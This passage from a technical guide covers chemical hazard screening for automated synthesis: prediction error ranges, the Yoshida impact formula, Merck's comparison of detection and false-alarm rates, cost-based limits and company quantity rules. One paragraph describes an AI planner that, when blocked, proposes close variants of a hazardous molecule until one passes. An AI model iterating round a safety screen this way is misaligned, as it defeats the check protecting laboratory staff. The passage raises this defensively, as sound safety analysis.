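An error of 654 J/g is larger than the 500 J/g threshold that a screen might compare the prediction with. Such a model might still help chemists choose which rings to test first, but it could not justify skipping a test. Baati mentions a rule of thumb that allows one adjustable number for every five compounds, or about six for a set of 32.

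At EPFL, Baati, Nanchen and colleagues (2016) fitted 18-term formulas to measurements of 18 compounds in *Thermal Stability Predictions for Inherently Safe Process Design Using Molecular-Based Modelling Approaches*. The average error in decomposition energy was 0% for those compounds and 58% for five others. For peak temperature, the average error rose from 0% to 25%. They suspected overfitting. In their worked example, lauroyl peroxide, the predicted energy is 323 kJ/mol and the measured energy is 322.9 kJ/mol. But this compound was used to develop the model, so the agreement does not show that the method would work on a new peroxide. The paper also describes a study by other researchers of onset temperatures in 16 organic peroxides, in which R² fell from 0.957 to 0.108 under cross-validation. With a different fitting method, the cross-validated R² for the same peroxides was 0.859.

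A small dataset can be useful if the compounds are closely related and the descriptors have a physical connection to the property. *Quantum descriptor-based machine-learning modelling of thermal hazard of cyclic sulfamidates* (Dabros, Muenkler and colleagues, 2025) used only 29 measurements for one family of drug building blocks. Three models based on quantum-chemical descriptors had errors close to 100 J/g and put nearly every compound in the right hazard class. Agreement between three models is more reassuring than a high R² from one. However, these models predicted the heat of reaction with strong bases, which is a different hazard from decomposition.

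### Reporting a range

A single predicted temperature doesn't show these uncertainties. Suppose the invented model predicted 150 °C for a new ring compound, and its errors followed a bell curve. With the 14 °C error from fitting, the 95% range would be about 123–177 °C. With the 52 °C error from cross-validation, it would be about 48–252 °C. The robot's overnight run at 80 °C is below the first range but inside the second. Onset temperature also drops as scale increases, which would reduce the safety margin further.

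Conformal prediction, a common method, can give each prediction a range without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, which they seldom do. Some measured compounds are kept out of the fitting. The program predicts each of them, sorts the errors by size and finds the size that about 95% of them do not exceed. It then adds that amount to each new prediction and subtracts it to get the two ends of the range. A 95% range requires setting aside at least 19 compounds, which is more than half of a dataset of 32. With exactly 19, the program has to use the largest error. For temperatures, the screen should use the lower end of the range wherever a rule requires an onset.

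Any such error range is reliable only if the new molecule resembles the compounds used to estimate it. Otherwise, the true error may be much larger, and the calculation will not show this.

### Molecules unlike the training data

The applicability domain is the range of structures similar enough to a model's training data for its predictions to be trusted. A screen needs to check that a molecule falls within this domain before using any of these models, because a program will produce a temperature for almost any structure it can read.

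The crudest check is whether a molecule contains elements or groups that the training data lacks. The compounds that Gou and colleagues used contain only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and none has a bond between two oxygens as its weakest. The training data therefore provides no basis for predictions about benzoyl peroxide or the chlorine compound that exploded at Optima Belle.

For linear models, statisticians also use leverage, which measures how far a molecule's descriptors are from the centre of the training data:

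h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x holds the new molecule's descriptors and X is the table of descriptors for the training compounds. A common warning level is 3p/n, for p adjustable numbers and n compounds. With 44 descriptors and 32 compounds, the inverse in this formula does not exist, so the developers would have to cut the number of descriptors before they could calculate a leverage at all.

Fingerprint similarity is another option, but adding an azide to a stable drug barely changes the score, as described earlier. Comparing the energetic group and the atoms within two or three bonds of it would be safer. The surrounding atoms matter because even a small change in them can shift the onset temperature. Among the bulky diazo compounds, moving a chlorine to the next position on the ring lowered it by about 20 °C.

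Disagreement between models is also a warning. For 5-aminotetrazole, two of Baati's models predicted decomposition energies of about 2,060 and 1,900 J/g, close to the measured value of roughly 2,030. But the average for its cluster was only 380 J/g, which would have put it below the United Nations threshold. Baati advises measuring by DSC when estimates differ this much. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same compounds tend to make the same mistakes.

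Drug chemistry will often fall outside the domain. Most of the large datasets on sensitivity come from research on military and other explosives, which usually have more energetic groups for their size than pharmaceutical intermediates do. An intermediate may also be a salt or contain sulphur, chlorine or phosphorus. Quayle and colleagues left out salts, hydrates and liquids, which excludes losartan potassium, hydroxybenzotriazole hydrate and every liquid peroxide. Conversely, Gou and colleagues found that bond-energy models trained on ordinary organic molecules did poorly on energetic ones. A screen for a drug laboratory would do better with a model trained on the laboratory's own DSC results, even if there are only a few hundred, provided it is used only on families that the data covers.

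When a molecule is outside the domain, the screen should record the onset temperature and impact sensitivity as unknown and keep any flags from the structure check and the energy calculation. It should leave the predicted values out of the record, because a later program might mistake a prediction such as "180 °C" for a measurement.

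## Choosing how strict the screen should be

A laboratory has to set a limit on predicted energy or onset temperature before it can use either to screen molecules. A stricter limit catches more hazardous substances but also stops more harmless ones. To choose a limit, the laboratory needs to know each rule's detection rate (the share of hazardous substances it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless substances it flags). Both rates are available for only a few of the rules described so far. The best-measured figures are for impact sensitivity. *Another Look at the Yoshida Correlation for Predicting Impact Sensitivity* (Margelefsky, 2024), from the US drug company Merck, reports them from tests of some formulas that the industry has relied on for decades.

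### The Yoshida formula

In 1987, Tadao Yoshida and colleagues in Japan proposed a way to predict impact sensitivity from a single DSC measurement. Their formula is

SS = log Q − 0.72 log(T − 25) − 0.98,

where the logarithms are to base 10, Q is the decomposition energy in calories per gram and T is the onset temperature in °C. SS stands for shock sensitivity, and a score of zero or more predicts that a blow could set the substance off. A companion formula with different constants predicts whether an explosion could spread through the material.

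In the tozasertib work, for example, the suspect salt released 856 J/g (205 cal/g), with an onset of 293 °C. Its score is 2.31 − 0.72 × 2.43 − 0.98 = −0.42, so it passes. It is easy to enter the energy in joules instead of calories by mistake, which would add 0.62 to every score and make the salt fail.

Pfizer's stricter version uses the initiation temperature, where the heat flow first leaves the baseline, instead of the higher onset temperature. The scores in *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* imply that it also reduces the weight on temperature from 0.72 to about 0.54. The stricter version gives the same salt a score of 0.10 and flags it. The table shows the lowest decomposition energy that each version would flag.

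| Temperature entered | Yoshida | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 890 J/g | 410 J/g |
| 200 °C | 1,650 J/g | 650 J/g |
| 300 °C | 2,280 J/g | 830 J/g |

Some compounds score almost exactly at the threshold. 3,5-Dinitrobenzoic acid, the possible breakdown product in the same work, scores −0.03 on Yoshida's impact formula. The paper's text describes this as a fail, though strictly it is a narrow pass. About 8% more energy would make it a fail, and using a different crucible could easily change the measured energy by that much.

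Margelefsky obtained a scan of the original Japanese paper and found that Yoshida's group had based the impact formula on just over 20 data points. Only about six were for substances that were not sensitive, which is too few to tell much about how often the formula gives false alarms. Many of the others were high explosives, and some were mixtures of two chemicals. One substance released its heat in two separate peaks, so Yoshida devised an averaging method just for that data point.

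The formula nevertheless became standard. Seven of ten drug companies in an industry survey reported using it, and an ASTM standard includes it. Several companies found that it missed too many hazards and shifted the cutoff until it caught all their positive test results, though Margelefsky notes that they largely ignored the negative ones.

### Merck's test of the rules

Margelefsky and AstraZeneca's Ben Dobson collected 382 compounds that had both DSC and Fallhammer results, using data from journals and the files of Merck, AstraZeneca and Boehringer Ingelheim. They favoured drug intermediates and reagents over high explosives, and left out mixtures and compounds with very complicated DSC curves. Seventy of the compounds were sensitive to impact.

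| Rule | Sensitive compounds caught (of 70) | Missed | False alarms (of 312) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida | 57 | 13 | 133 | 81% | 43% |
| Merck's version | 62 | 8 | 175 | 89% | 56% |
| 800 J/g or more | 69 | 1 | 245 | 99% | 79% |
| Pfizer's version | 70 | 0 | 263 | 100% | 84% |

Each step towards fewer misses adds 18 to 70 false alarms. Pfizer's version has no misses, but it clears only 49 of the 382 compounds. The plain energy limit does almost as well without using temperature, so the temperature term probably adds little.

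Overall accuracy is again a bad guide. Yoshida's formula is right for 62% of the compounds and Pfizer's for 31%, but a rule that never flagged anything would be right for 82%.

Margelefsky then tried to improve on these rules with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a compound's properties, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The regression related sensitivity to molecular weight, a form of oxygen balance, the number of azo groups, initiation temperature and the logarithm of decomposition energy, along with products of pairs of these. Of the five properties, oxygen balance had the strongest statistical link to sensitivity. Decomposition energy had little effect by itself once the others were in the model. The regression needs a structure for each compound, so the comparison covers only the 294 compounds that had one.

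| Rule | Missed (of 70) | False alarms (of 224) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida | 13 | 127 | 81% | 57% |
| Regression, semi-conservative | 11 | 58 | 84% | 26% |
| Regression, conservative | 1 | 136 | 99% | 61% |
| 800 J/g or more | 1 | 204 | 99% | 91% |
| Pfizer's version | 0 | 216 | 100% | 96% |

The semi-conservative regression misses slightly fewer compounds than Yoshida's formula and raises less than half as many false alarms. Margelefsky's presentation gives this regression's accuracy as 85%, but the counts come to 225 correct out of 294, or 77%. The conservative regression and the 800 J/g limit each miss one compound, but the regression raises a third fewer false alarms. These improvements are real but probably smaller than they look, because the counts seem to include compounds that Margelefsky used to fit the regression.

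All of these rules use measured values, which don't exist for unmade molecules. A screen could use predicted values instead, but the prediction errors would carry through to the result. Suppose models predict an energy of 1,000 J/g and an onset of 150 °C for a new compound. Yoshida's formula gives it a score of −0.11, which passes. If the true onset is 100 °C, or the true energy is 1,300 J/g, the formula would flag the compound when given the correct value. Errors of that size are common for predictions from structure.

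Some models don't need the measurement. The best one from Quayle and colleagues was 79% accurate, but it was built to separate two categories of energetic material, so that figure would not apply to a drug laboratory's intermediates.

The formulas are therefore best used at a later stage. Screening a molecule's structure determines whether a robot makes a few milligrams, and a DSC run on those milligrams then provides the numbers needed to decide about a larger batch.

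### What a flag is worth

In Merck's collection, 30% of Yoshida's flags were right. A working laboratory would see a much lower figure, because hazardous compounds are rarer there. The share of hazardous substances among everything screened is the base rate. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

d b / (d b + f (1 − b)).

If 1 in 100 of 10,000 compounds is hazardous, Yoshida's formula would flag 81 of the 100 hazardous compounds and about 4,220 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 2 in every 100 flagged compounds would be hazardous.

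| Base rate | Flags that are right | Hazardous compounds among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (Merck's collection) | 30% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 9% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. At a base rate of 1%, a pass lowers the chance that a compound is hazardous from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300. That reduction is useful, but a chemist would be wrong to assume that a compound is safe because it passed.

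The base rate of hazardous molecules varies with the chemistry a project explores. A project that joins acids to amines might have almost no hazardous products, while one that explores azides could have many. The rate also depends on which checks have run before a given rule. If a structure check has already removed every molecule without an explosophore, a higher share of the remaining compounds are hazardous, so a flag from the next rule is more likely to be correct.

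The false-alarm rate also varies with the compounds being screened. In Merck's data, the 88 compounds with no structure on file were all insensitive, and Yoshida's formula wrongly flagged 6 of them (7%). It wrongly flagged 57% of the insensitive compounds that had structures. If 1% of the screened compounds were sensitive, about 11 in 100 flags would be correct at the 7% rate, and between 1 and 2 in 100 at the 57% rate. A laboratory that uses a published error rate should therefore check what sort of compounds it came from, and replace it with its own rate once it has enough results.

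An AI planner can also change the base rate. When the screen blocks a molecule, the planner may propose a close relative, then another. If each of five hazardous variants had an independent 19% chance of passing the screen, the chance that at least one passed would be 65%. Close relatives tend to get similar scores, so the real figure would usually be lower. Even so, a variant that passes after four refusals deserves more suspicion than one that passes the first time, and the screen can only account for this if it keeps a history of each request.

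### False alarms add up over a run

The screen checks every substance that a run could produce, and one flag is enough to stop the run. If each harmless substance has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among 20 substances is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33.

A seemingly precise rule would then interrupt a third of all harmless runs. Keeping that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per substance. At Yoshida's false-alarm rate of 43%, almost every run would stop.

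The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but in a laboratory they seldom are. All 192 wells of a plate may share a coupling reagent, so a false alarm on that reagent stops the whole plate. Without that alarm, the plate may run with few interruptions. The average number of stopped wells is the same as with independent alarms, but the planner has to deal with whole plates stopping rather than scattered wells.

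Reusing earlier reviews also reduces interruptions. Most of the 20 substances will be solvents, reagents and by-products that the laboratory has encountered before. If a chemist has already reviewed 15 of them in the same state and in at least the same amount, only five can trigger a new alarm, and the chance of an interruption falls to about 10%.

Long lists of substances can also make a screen look better than it is. Suppose a run contains 19 harmless substances and one hazardous by-product that the screen misses. There is still a 32% chance that the screen flags at least one of the harmless substances. The run would then be recorded as a dangerous one that the screen stopped, but the reviewer would be looking at the wrong molecule and might well clear it. Developers should count a detection only when the screen flags the hazardous substance.

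### Setting the limit by cost

A regression gives a probability, so somebody still has to decide how high it must be before the screen intervenes. Let p be the probability that a substance is hazardous, C the cost of blocking a harmless one and L the average loss from letting a hazardous one through. Blocking costs (1 − p)C on average, because it is a mistake only when the substance is harmless. Allowing the run costs pL. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

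pL > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to p > C / (C + L). The limit that minimizes the expected loss is therefore

p* = C / (C + L).

L must account for most hazardous substances not exploding on most occasions. The figures below are invented for illustration. A needless block costs $500 in delay and a chemist's time, and a hazardous compound has a 5% chance of decomposing violently during the run or later handling.

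| | A few milligrams behind a shield | A gram that someone will scrape out |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if it decomposes violently | $20,000 (equipment and lost time) | $5 million (serious injury and a shutdown) |
| Average loss, L | $1,000 | $250,000 |
| Cost of a needless block, C | $500 | $500 |
| Limit, p* | 33% | 0.2% |

The same molecule can be acceptable in a milligram run and unacceptable in a gram run, even if the assessment of its chemistry hasn't changed. A single limit for the whole laboratory would be far too strict for milligram runs or far too lax for gram runs.

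These limits also show when a rule is worth consulting. At a base rate of 1%, a compound that Yoshida's formula flags has a 1.9% chance of being sensitive, and one that passes has a 0.33% chance. Both chances are well below the 33% limit for the milligram run, which should go ahead whatever the formula's result, but above the 0.2% limit for the gram run, which needs better evidence in either case. The formula changes the decision only when L is between about 52 and 306 times C, or roughly $26,000 to $153,000 here.

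A laboratory can use a similar comparison to choose between rules. On Merck's 294 compounds, moving from the semi-conservative regression to the conservative one avoids 10 misses and adds 78 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 7.8 times as bad as a false alarm. But 24% of those compounds were sensitive. If only 1% were, the change would add about 240 false alarms for each miss avoided, so a miss would have to be about 240 times as bad. The conservative regression still looks like an easy choice for a gram-scale run, but not for a few milligrams.

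Nobody knows L to within a factor of ten, and for a gram-scale run that uncertainty changes p* by nearly the same factor. Some people will also object to measuring a serious injury and a lost afternoon on the same scale, particularly when the person who opens the enclosure isn't the one who gains from the faster schedule. The laboratory could instead fix the number of missed hazards it will tolerate and accept however many false alarms result. Suppose a site makes 5,000 compounds a year on the gram scale, 1% of them hazardous, and will tolerate one miss in ten years. It needs to catch 499 of every 500 hazards, but no collection of test results described here is large enough to show that a rule meets that target.

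### The case for a strict screen

Explosions during synthesis are rare, so a laboratory can run a lax screen for years without trouble and reasonably conclude that its limits are fine. The first evidence to the contrary may be an injury, possibly a permanent one such as a lost hand. Blocking a safe molecule is a less serious mistake because the laboratory can reverse it the next morning.

Drug intermediates do cause such accidents at larger scale. *Investigating a Complex Energetic Decomposition Incident using Kinetic Modelling* (Rowe and Middle, 2022) describes a batch that decomposed unexpectedly at a British pharmaceutical plant in 2019 and overpressurised its drying vessel. Nobody was seriously hurt, though someone could have been, and contamination spread widely through the facility. A laboratory that estimates L only from injuries would count almost nothing for this event, because it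 would leave out the clean-up and the close call.

A strict screen also does little harm when chemists can do the work another way. In the tozasertib project, the chemists did not need to determine which formula classified the suspect salt correctly, because they already wanted to replace its dinitrobenzoate part, which made the product slow to filter. They used an iodide salt instead and got a 95% yield on a 100 g scale, so C was close to zero or even negative for that molecule.

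### The case against

The argument against a strict rule is that it stops too much harmless chemistry. According to Tickner and colleagues, industry already regards the United Nations criteria for identifying potential explosives as significantly over-conservative for general chemical processing. The smaller tests that replace them can also be too conservative. In the mini-autoclave, compounds with a single nitro group can receive the top explosive rank simply because they release a lot of gas in a tightly closed vessel.

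There is little evidence on how many ordinary drugs the common rules would flag. Tickner and colleagues report only that the majority of materials AstraZeneca makes and processes qualify for the United Nations exemptions based on explosophores and the 500 J/g threshold, and they give no percentage for the rest. A structure check alone would flag more compounds than that remainder, because the energy exemption depends on a DSC result. A laboratory can get a better answer in an afternoon by running its proposed screen over a list of approved drugs and everything it has made in the past five years. If the screen stops a large share of compounds that chemists have handled for years without incident, the developers can see which pattern or limit is responsible before the screen goes into use.

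The molecules that a strict screen stops are disproportionately rich in nitrogen, like the tetrazole ring in losartan. Nitrogen rings are among the most useful building blocks in drug design, and a planner that learns from the screen's rejections may stop proposing whole families of molecules. That loss is nearly impossible to measure because the drugs are never made. It can be exaggerated, though. The long wait for test results on the cancer drug in *Explosivity* did not stall the project.

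Wasted review is easier to count. If only 2 in 100 flags are correct, a chemist who spends 20 minutes on each flag works for about 17 hours per real hazard. Few people stay attentive at that rate. Once reviewers start approving flagged molecules by habit, fewer hazards are caught than the screen's detection rate suggests. Suppose reviewers look properly at 95% of the flags from a rule that detects 81% of hazards, but only 70% of the flags from a stricter rule that detects them all. Review would then catch 77% of hazards under the first rule and 70% under the stricter one, making the stricter rule more dangerous. These attention figures are invented, but a laboratory can measure its own by slipping known hazards into the review queue.

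AstraZeneca's use of its pressure test suggests that a screen can be strict about some hazards and relaxed about others. The test correctly predicted only about 70% of the positive results in tests of explosive power and of whether a detonation travels through a material. Tickner and colleagues judged that correlation poor and do not claim that a pass rules out detonation. They still consider a pass acceptable for plant use if the material also withstands heat, local ignition and impact, because nothing on the plant could deliver the shock of a detonation. Missing about 30% of the positives is acceptable only where no such shock is possible. By the same reasoning, a robot's screen could relax its limit on impact sensitivity for a product that remains dissolved, and tighten it when the plan includes scraping or grinding.

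### Estimating what the screen misses

A screen's errors are hard to see in routine use. If blocked compounds are never made, nobody learns which flags were false alarms. The compounds that pass are made, but most of the hazardous ones among them will not explode, so a missed hazard looks like a correct pass. A year without accidents is therefore weak evidence of a high detection rate.

Published comparisons have a related bias. At Merck, a compound that Yoshida's formula flags usually goes on to a Fallhammer test. One that passes is less likely to be tested, so sensitive compounds that the formula missed have fewer chances of entering the data. In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 compounds. The rule flags 100, the laboratory tests them all, and 20 are sensitive. It also tests a random 45 of the 900 that passed and finds one sensitive compound. Among the tested compounds, the rule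 caught 20 of the 21 sensitive ones, or 95%. But the laboratory tested only one in 20 of the compounds that passed, so the one miss it found implies about 20 misses in total. The better estimate of the detection rate is therefore 20 out of 40, or 50%.

The remedy, as in the same example, is to test a random sample of the compounds that pass and weight each result by the number of compounds it represents. DSC makes this practical because it uses only a few milligrams of a product the robot has already made. The Fallhammer test is harder to use this way because eight hammer drops at 100 mg each take 0.8 grams, and making that much of an unknown compound creates some of the risk that the audit is meant to measure.

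A purely random audit is inefficient when hazards are rare. If a laboratory runs DSC on 300 passed compounds and finds no hazards, the hazard rate among passes could still be 1%, or 100 hazardous compounds in 10,000 passes. The laboratory can find misses faster by testing more of the compounds that scored just below the screen's limit, but it then needs to record each compound's chance of selection and correct for it when estimating the hazard rate. It should still sample some compounds with very low scores, because a broken structure pattern can give a dangerous molecule a score of zero.

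The laboratory can make and test a few milligrams of randomly selected blocked compounds, provided a chemist agrees that each is safe to make in that amount. The results give a false-alarm rate for that group, but not for the compounds judged too dangerous to make at all.

Comparing two separate rules can also help estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose later testing confirms 46 hazards that at least one of the rules had flagged. The first rule caught 40 of them, the second caught 30, and both caught 24. If the rules are independent, the total number of hazards is about 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, so both rules missed about four. Hazard rules usually miss some of the same molecules, such as those with an explosophore that is on nobody's list, so the real number of misses is likely to be higher.

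### Why zero misses is not a zero miss rate

Pfizer's version caught all 70 sensitive compounds in Merck's collection. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses among 70 would be (1 − m)⁷⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is 4.2%, so the rule could still miss about one hazard in 24. Dividing 3 by the number of hazards tested gives approximately the same limit.

| Rule | Misses among 70 | Miss rate could plausibly be as high as |
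|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's version | 0 | 4.2% |
| 800 J/g or more | 1 | 6.6% |

The difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance. A rule would have to catch 299 sensitive compounds in a row to show, with the same confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%. The site that wanted to catch 499 hazards in every 500 would need a rule that caught about 1,500 in a row.

With a base rate of 1% and a miss rate at the 4.2% bound, a compound that passes Pfizer's version would still have about a 0.27% chance of being sensitive. That is above the 0.2% limit for the gram-scale run, so a perfect score on 70 compounds would not be enough to show that the screen meets the limit.

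Even the 4.2% figure assumes that the 70 compounds are a fair test. Companies set their stricter lines by trying to capture every positive result they had, which may partly explain why there were zero misses. The tozasertib paper traces Pfizer's formula to a 2018 study of peptide coupling reagents, and Merck's collection also includes coupling reagents. If the same compounds are in both, Pfizer's line was tested partly on the data used to set it.

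The labels are uncertain too. AstraZeneca reports a positive if any of eight drops causes an explosion. A compound that explodes on average once in 20 drops at the test energy has a 66% chance of not exploding in any of the eight, so some of the 312 "insensitive" compounds may be sensitive, and some of the predictions counted as Yoshida's false alarms may have been correct. Margelefsky adds that companies define a positive differently, and that some papers report only a test with an ordinary hammer.

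Explosives researchers argue about the same weakness. *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (2026) objects to treating the limiting energies that standard tests report as if they were the energy at which half of all blows cause an explosion. The 50% energy has a clear statistical definition, and mixing the two adds noise to the data used to train models. In *Impact and Friction Sensitivity of Reactive Chemicals*, Muravyev, Meerov and colleagues examined how widely results vary in the literature and in their own measurements. They recommend a set of 83 chemicals with the most reliable values as a benchmark. It would be a cleaner test of a screening rule than Merck's, though it has fewer than a quarter as many compounds.

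Larger collections can cover fewer compounds than their size suggests. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses one with 1,533 measurements but only 516 compounds. Nearly a third of the measurements are for one explosive, PETN, and five explosives account for more than half. A model that learned those five well could score highly on a random sample of the measurements and still fail on most new molecules. A miss rate should therefore count each compound once, and a family of near-identical compounds should probably count for little more than one.

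## Deciding what to do with a flagged compound

A flagged compound needs attention, but most flagged requests should end in "limit", "test" or "refer to a person" rather than refusal. Much of the danger often comes from the plan, such as the amount, the drying step or the capped vial, and a planner can change all of these and still get the molecule.

### Making the run safer

Reducing the amount is usually the simplest change. Cutting a 2-gram batch to 50 mg removes 97.5% of the energy, however much the compound releases per gram. *Communicating Safety Information 2019* (2022), from the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), describes an accident at Texas Tech University after student researchers scaled up their synthesis of potentially energetic materials a hundredfold without assessing the danger. They wanted to run every test on one batch. A screen should therefore check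 a request again whenever the amount increases, even if the extra material is for safety tests.

The limit also has to cover the laboratory's total stock of the substance. Otherwise a planner that needs 20 grams could order 400 batches of 50 mg and pool them without any single run exceeding the limit.

Keeping a compound in solution shields it from blows and friction, and the solvent absorbs some of the heat if it decomposes. With r grams of solvent for each gram of compound, and the same heat capacity c for both, the temperature rise is

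ΔT = Q / ((1 + r) c).

A compound that releases 1,000 J/g would heat itself by 500 K when dry, by 167 K in twice its weight of solvent, by 83 K in five times its weight and by 45 K in ten times. Twice its weight of solvent is enough to prevent an accident with a spatula, but a rise of 167 K would boil most solvents and could burst a capped vial. The screen should calculate the temperature rise for each run as well as apply a fixed dilution rule.

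Forbidding the robot to dry a compound can keep it from reaching its most dangerous state. Rowe and Middle report that, after the 2019 accident in a British drying vessel, investigators found the pharmaceutical intermediate inside was prone to extremely energetic decomposition. Leaving some water in the solid can help, but keeping the compound dissolved is more dependable. In AstraZeneca's pressure test, the pressure rise took 4 milliseconds for dry 2,4-dinitrophenylhydrazine and 53 seconds for the same compound with 30% water, which passed easily. The wet material still burst the tube in the Koenen test, probably because the water boiled off first.

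Banning sealed heating is just as useful. Tickner and colleagues advise chemists not to enclose potentially explosive material, because the gas it gives off may rupture the container. They also recommend oil baths over heating blocks for solutions, since a block can create local hot spots. Many robots have only heating blocks, so the screen may need to set a lower maximum temperature.

The planner can also look for another route, as the tozasertib chemists did when they replaced a suspect salt with an iodide. They measured the iodide too, and *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* reports that it had a low decomposition energy and passed the hazard formulas. A new route brings new reagents and by-products, so the planner has to restart the screen from the list of substances.

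If nobody knows how a compound decomposes, the robot can make a milligram-scale batch for DSC. Each run uses 1–3 mg, so 20 mg is enough for several. When the plan cannot avoid a hazard, or two pieces of evidence conflict, a safety specialist should decide. A synthesis should be refused only when even a milligram-scale batch is too dangerous, as with the azide reactions that Treitler and Leung would keep out of a general laboratory.

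### Vertex's workflow

Drug companies already use graded procedures like these. Sperry (2019), in *Process Safety at Vertex Pharmaceuticals*, describes one for reactions smaller than 5 litres. A chemist first checks the structure for explosophores, and the result determines when the compound needs DSC:

- **No explosophore:** above 25 grams. At or below that amount, the chemist contacts the safety group if gas release is a concern.
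- **One explosophore:** above 5 grams.
- **More than one:** at any scale.

Vertex's safety staff then put the DSC result into Yoshida's formulas. If a compound looks hazardous, the follow-up can include a Fallhammer test, a literature search and accelerating rate calorimetry (ARC). The company also stores such compounds cold, keeps quantities small and notifies vendors.

A separate rule calls for specialist advice if decomposition starts below 150 °C and releases more than 150 J/g. An energy of 150 J/g is less than a third of the United Nations threshold for explosives, but it could still heat a dry solid by 75 K.

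The workflow is easy to program, but it covers only the decision to run DSC. Under it, a compound with one azide group needs no measurement at 4 grams, even though 1 gram of an explosive can seriously injure someone holding it. Vertex's chemists can judge whether to dry the compound or scrape it out, but a robot needs written restrictions on both.

### AstraZeneca's quantity limits

AstraZeneca's 2015 procedure assigns a compound to a lower-risk or higher-risk class based on its structure, then sets precautions according to the amount of compound.

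| Amount | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 mg | Do not heat dry, strike or grind; use plastic spatulas | The same, and store in plastic |
| 100 mg to 1 g | The same | Do not isolate; keep in at least five times its weight of solvent |
| 1–10 g | The same, and store in plastic | As above |
| Over 10 g | Consult the safety group; do not isolate; keep in at least twice its weight of solvent | As above |

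The safety group can relax the limits on isolating a compound, but it needs test results to do so for the higher-risk class. Before microwave heating, a lower-risk compound must be in at least ten times its weight of solvent, and amounts above 1 gram must also have been through safety testing. Higher-risk compounds need both the solvent and the testing even below 100 mg, and chemists may not microwave more than that.

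The two companies' rules differ most for a small molecule with a single azide group. Vertex's workflow calls for DSC only above 5 grams, while AstraZeneca advises against isolating more than 100 mg. Because one rule covers testing and the other covers isolation, a screen can apply both by keeping the compound dissolved above 100 mg and requiring DSC above 5 grams if nothing has triggered it earlier.

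### How O.R.E.O.S. scores a compound

O.R.E.O.S. combines several kinds of evidence into one number. Sperry and two Vertex colleagues published it in 2021 to identify risky materials before anyone plans large-scale chemistry. The name stands for oxygen balance, rule of six, explosive functional group, onset temperature and scale. CSB reproduces the scoring:

| Property | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
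|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-balance hazard | – | low | medium | high |
| Rule of six | – | pass | – | fail |
| Explosophore | none | – | – | one or more |
| Onset temperature | above 300 °C | 200–300 °C | 125–200 °C | below 125 °C |
| Scale | under 5 g | 5 to under 100 g | 100–500 g | over 500 g |

A total of 7–17 indicates a low hazard, 18–27 a medium hazard and 28–40 a high hazard. For a low hazard, the published advice is to consider accelerating rate calorimetry (ARC) or a small-scale explosivity test. For a medium hazard, one of these is required, and selected United Nations tests are recommended. For a high hazard, the United Nations tests are also required, and chemists should consider other methods.

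CSB scored the compound from the Optima Belle dryer after the accident. The compound failed the rule of six, contained explosophores, had a DSC onset of 114 °C and was in a batch of about 4 tonnes, and it received 8 points for each of these. CSB gave no score for oxygen balance, because the formula assumes combustion and this compound decomposes differently. The total was 32, which is a high hazard even with one property unscored.

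For a smaller batch of 1 gram, the same compound's rating would depend on how the software handles the missing oxygen balance. If it scores the missing value as zero, the total is 8 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 25, a medium hazard, although the lowest possible score for oxygen balance is 2. If it assumes the worst and adds 8, the total is 33, a high hazard.

O.R.E.O.S. also distinguishes poorly between small amounts. It gives both 50 mg and 4.9 grams one point for scale, although the larger batch contains 98 times as much energy. Its standard advice is also hard to apply with so little material, since the ARC test on the Optima Belle compound used 3.86 grams. A screen could use the score to prioritise compounds for testing, but the screen needs separate quantity limits.

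### Scoring a compound before anyone has measured it

The score also requires an onset temperature, which is normally measured by DSC. But DSC requires a sample, and for a compound that hasn't been made, the score is needed to decide whether the robot can make one.

One solution is to calculate the total for every possible onset. If the scores for the other four properties add up to S, the total is between S + 1 and S + 8. Whatever its onset, the compound is a low hazard when S is 9 or less, medium when S is 17–19, and high when S is 27 or more. For any other value of S, the onset could change the band.

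In those cases, the screen should start with the worst score, 8 points. A prediction could justify a lower score only if the molecule lies within the model's applicability domain and the lower end of the predicted range is high enough. For example, if a model predicts 230 °C with a range of 130–330 °C, the score should be 4 points, based on 130 °C, even though 230 °C would earn only 2.

The robot can then make a few milligrams under the restrictions set by the cautious score. Once DSC gives a reliable result, that result replaces the assumed value and the screen runs again. The new result may be worse than the prediction, so the screen must also recheck any queued runs that relied on the old value.

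### When to trust the first DSC result

Even with these precautions, one bad measurement can lead a screen to clear a hazardous compound. Scientific Update describes a new azide reagent that its makers reported as stable because their DSC curve showed only heat absorption. Other chemists repeated the test in a high-pressure crucible and found that the reagent released more than 1,000 J/g.

Software can check several conditions before it accepts a result:

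- **Crucible:** sealed and rated for high pressure. Crimped aluminium pans, sometimes sold as "hermetic", withstand a few bar at most.
- **Weight:** the same before and after the run, since a significant loss suggests a leak.
- **Heating rate:** recorded, and preferably 2.5–5 °C a minute. In Scientific Update's example, the peak was about 30 °C higher at 8 °C a minute than at 0.5.
- **Temperature range:** wide enough to include the decomposition. AstraZeneca heats its samples to 500 °C.
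- **Sample:** as pure and as dry as the material the robot will handle, with similar impurities.

If any of these details is missing, the screen should treat the compound as unmeasured. That would rule out many published results. Scientific Update cites a survey of DSC safety data in chemistry journals from 2019, which found that the experimental details needed for comparison were often missing.

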